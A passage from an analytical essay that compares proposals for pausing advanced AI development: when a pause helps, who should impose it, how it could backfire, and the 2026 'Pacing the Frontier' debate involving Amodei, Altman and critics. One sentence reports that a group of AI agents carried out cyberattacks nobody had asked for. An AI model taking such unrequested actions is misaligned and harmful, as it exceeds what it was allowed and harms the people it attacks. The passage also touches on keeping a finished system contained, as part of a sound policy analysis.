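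The two pauses differ most in how high the risk of becoming permanent can be before they stop being worthwhile. On the total view, with other dangers at 0.1% a year, a 0.8% chance that the two-year pause becomes permanent is enough to cancel its benefit. For Gan's pause, the chance would have to be above 70%.

### When a pause should come

Bostrom thinks a pause of a given length would do the most good at a late stage, when developers can build the system, or have built it, but have not yet run it at full scale or released it widely, because they could then test the actual system. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowing to happen late, partly because more capable AIs can help with safety research.

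Gan's main scenario starts only once AI has fully automated software engineering. The best time for a 12-month pause is right at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Most people would already consider that late, so this result conflicts with Bostrom less than it seems to.

Pausing early works best because what researchers learn early makes every later model safer. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful, the best time to start the pause moves to the tenth month. Even then, the timing matters little, since a pause at the best time leaves a 27% risk and one at the start leaves 30%.

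Waiting too long to pause matters more. Three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months before the final model, when AI is improving fastest. By about month 17, running the current model is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that a pause adds more risk than it removes. Bostrom's late pause avoids this problem only if developers can keep the finished system safely contained while they study it.

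A month's delay loses about five million lives among existing people whenever it happens, so they should want the delay to come when it removes the most risk. On the total view, a month's delay loses so little that someone who holds this view could accept an early pause as well as a late one. Their concern about an early pause should be political. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

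Lifland wants companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible anyway. This is partly because he thinks stopping would show China that the United States is serious and would buy time to negotiate a slowdown by both countries.

### Who should impose it

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. A company that is six months ahead could spend those months on safety and still launch first. This needs no new law or authority, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But the delay would be short, since Bostrom says that any lead is only a few months and that it is currently unclear who is ahead. A four-month delay would be worthwhile for existing people if it cut the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, but it would be of little use if the problem needs many years,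 as Lifland thinks.

A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it would carry more risk of pointless bureaucracy, of pushing AI into military hands and of officials using it to seize power. He also thinks that officials who ordered a pause for practical reasons could later end it on the same grounds, but that a mass movement against AI might make the whole idea of superintelligence unacceptable. A government could instead allow a launch once a system met certain safety standards. Bostrom considers this better in theory, but doubts anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

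An international ban with proper inspections could close the military loophole, since no country would have an exemption for its own security projects. But it is also the kind of ban most likely to become permanent, because tight global enforcement, unlike a national ban, would leave no country where development could continue or restart. If enforcement were loose, work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

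A permanent ban would also be bad for people alive today, because they would live only as long as they already expect to and miss the centuries that a successful launch of advanced AI might add.

Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement that avoids some of these dangers. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to building dangerous systems, neither could risk stopping alone. But both governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle. The suspension would be too short for Lifland's purposes, but long enough for the kind of pause Bostrom has in mind.

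### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The most familiar is that the work would move to less careful companies or countries. The AI Futures Project replies that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and their spies would have less advanced methods to steal. This argument is plausible as long as China depends on American work, but it weakens as China catches up, which is why the group wants to move from domestic rules to an international agreement as early as possible.

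Another worry is that chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends. In Gan's model, this can reduce the risk, because a company that resumes with more computing power spends less time in each dangerous stage. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five points even if safety research achieves nothing. But the model assumes that moving to a stronger system is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster leaps are more dangerous, as Bostrom fears, the benefit could disappear.

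Bad rules could also crowd out real safety work. They might increase the risk directly too, because slower development keeps companies running dangerous models for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares of computing power would raise the risk by more than five points, and his version of the rule about older models would raise it by nearly 17. The AI Futures Project hopes to limit the problem by giving auditors the same access as employees and adjusting the shares as evidence comes in. These measures would reveal whether a rule had failed to slow companies down, but it is harder to see how auditors would discover that the extra time was not improving safety.

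Bostrom also fears that a pause could cause a recession and make people fight harder over what they have. The AI Futures Project's second rule addresses much of this concern, because companies would keep earning money from 70% of their computing power. Gan's safest policy does not address it, since customers would get nothing for two and a half years.

Enforcement might require powers that a government could abuse. The AI Futures Project accepts that its favourite rule is especially easy to abuse, because officials could pressure the assessors to punish a company they disliked. It points out that limits on computing power would apply to every company equally. That would reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't address Bostrom's larger fear that an apparatus built to control AI could push the world towards totalitarianism.

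Finally, a short pause could become permanent. The AI Futures Project presents a complete pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. Lifland would also resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. These are sensible ways to end a pause, but a future government might not want to use them.

The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the less these possibilities should weaken their support for a pause. On the total view, the two-year pause in the table gains 0.8 points, so a one in ten chance of a backfire that adds eight points of risk would cancel the gain. Gan's pause gains about 67 points, so it would still be a net gain after almost any mistake. This may partly explain why people who think a catastrophe is likely can seem careless about how a pause would work, while people who think it is unlikely can seem to raise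 every objection they can find.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

By the middle of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a request to make slowing down possible, so someone who thought it was too early to pause could have signed it.

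In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Earlier in the year, Häggström had accused him of pressing full speed ahead, partly because Amodei had ended another essay with "We have no time to lose." According to the Indian Express, Amodei changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

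The essay opens with the case for speed, which is about people now alive. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. So he accepts that people will die because of a delay, but argues that the extra safety is worth it. Based on the figures for existing people, a delay of one or two years would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points to be justified. He surely means a larger cut than that when he writes of greatly reducing the risk.

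He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. This position is closer to Häggström's demand for consent than to either way of counting lives.

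The strongest opposition came from governments and had little to do with lost cures. Alberto's September newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

These objections involve neither astronomical waste nor the daily death toll, but a race can still change the result on both views. If a rival would launch an equally dangerous system on the original date, the leader loses its position by pausing and doesn't reduce the risk. If the rival would be less careful, pausing adds risk. Anyone who uses either calculation to support a pause therefore has to assume that the rival will pause too, or that the leader can stay ahead.

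In a second essay, published at the end of November and quoted by Lifland, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build it first, that it would bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He had accepted the loss of some benefits for the sake of a slowdown, but here he counts lost benefits against a full stop. These positions are consistent, because one or two percent of people now alive would die during a slowdown of a year or two, whereas an indefinite stop would deny nearly all of them the chance of a much longer life.

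Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job. Lifland objects that the American lead is too short for the many years of work required, so a domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small. He argues mainly from existential risk and does not weigh it against the deaths during those years, though on the total view he hardly needs to. For a ten-year delay to be worthwhile for existing people, it would have to cut the risk by about seven percentage points, which is possible only if the risk is at least that high to begin with.

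The second essay also promises that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car.

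Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for the same research during each wait. Even a full 12-week delay would be worthwhile for existing people if it cut the risk by about 0.16 percentage points. On the total view, a cut of about 0.02 points would be enough.
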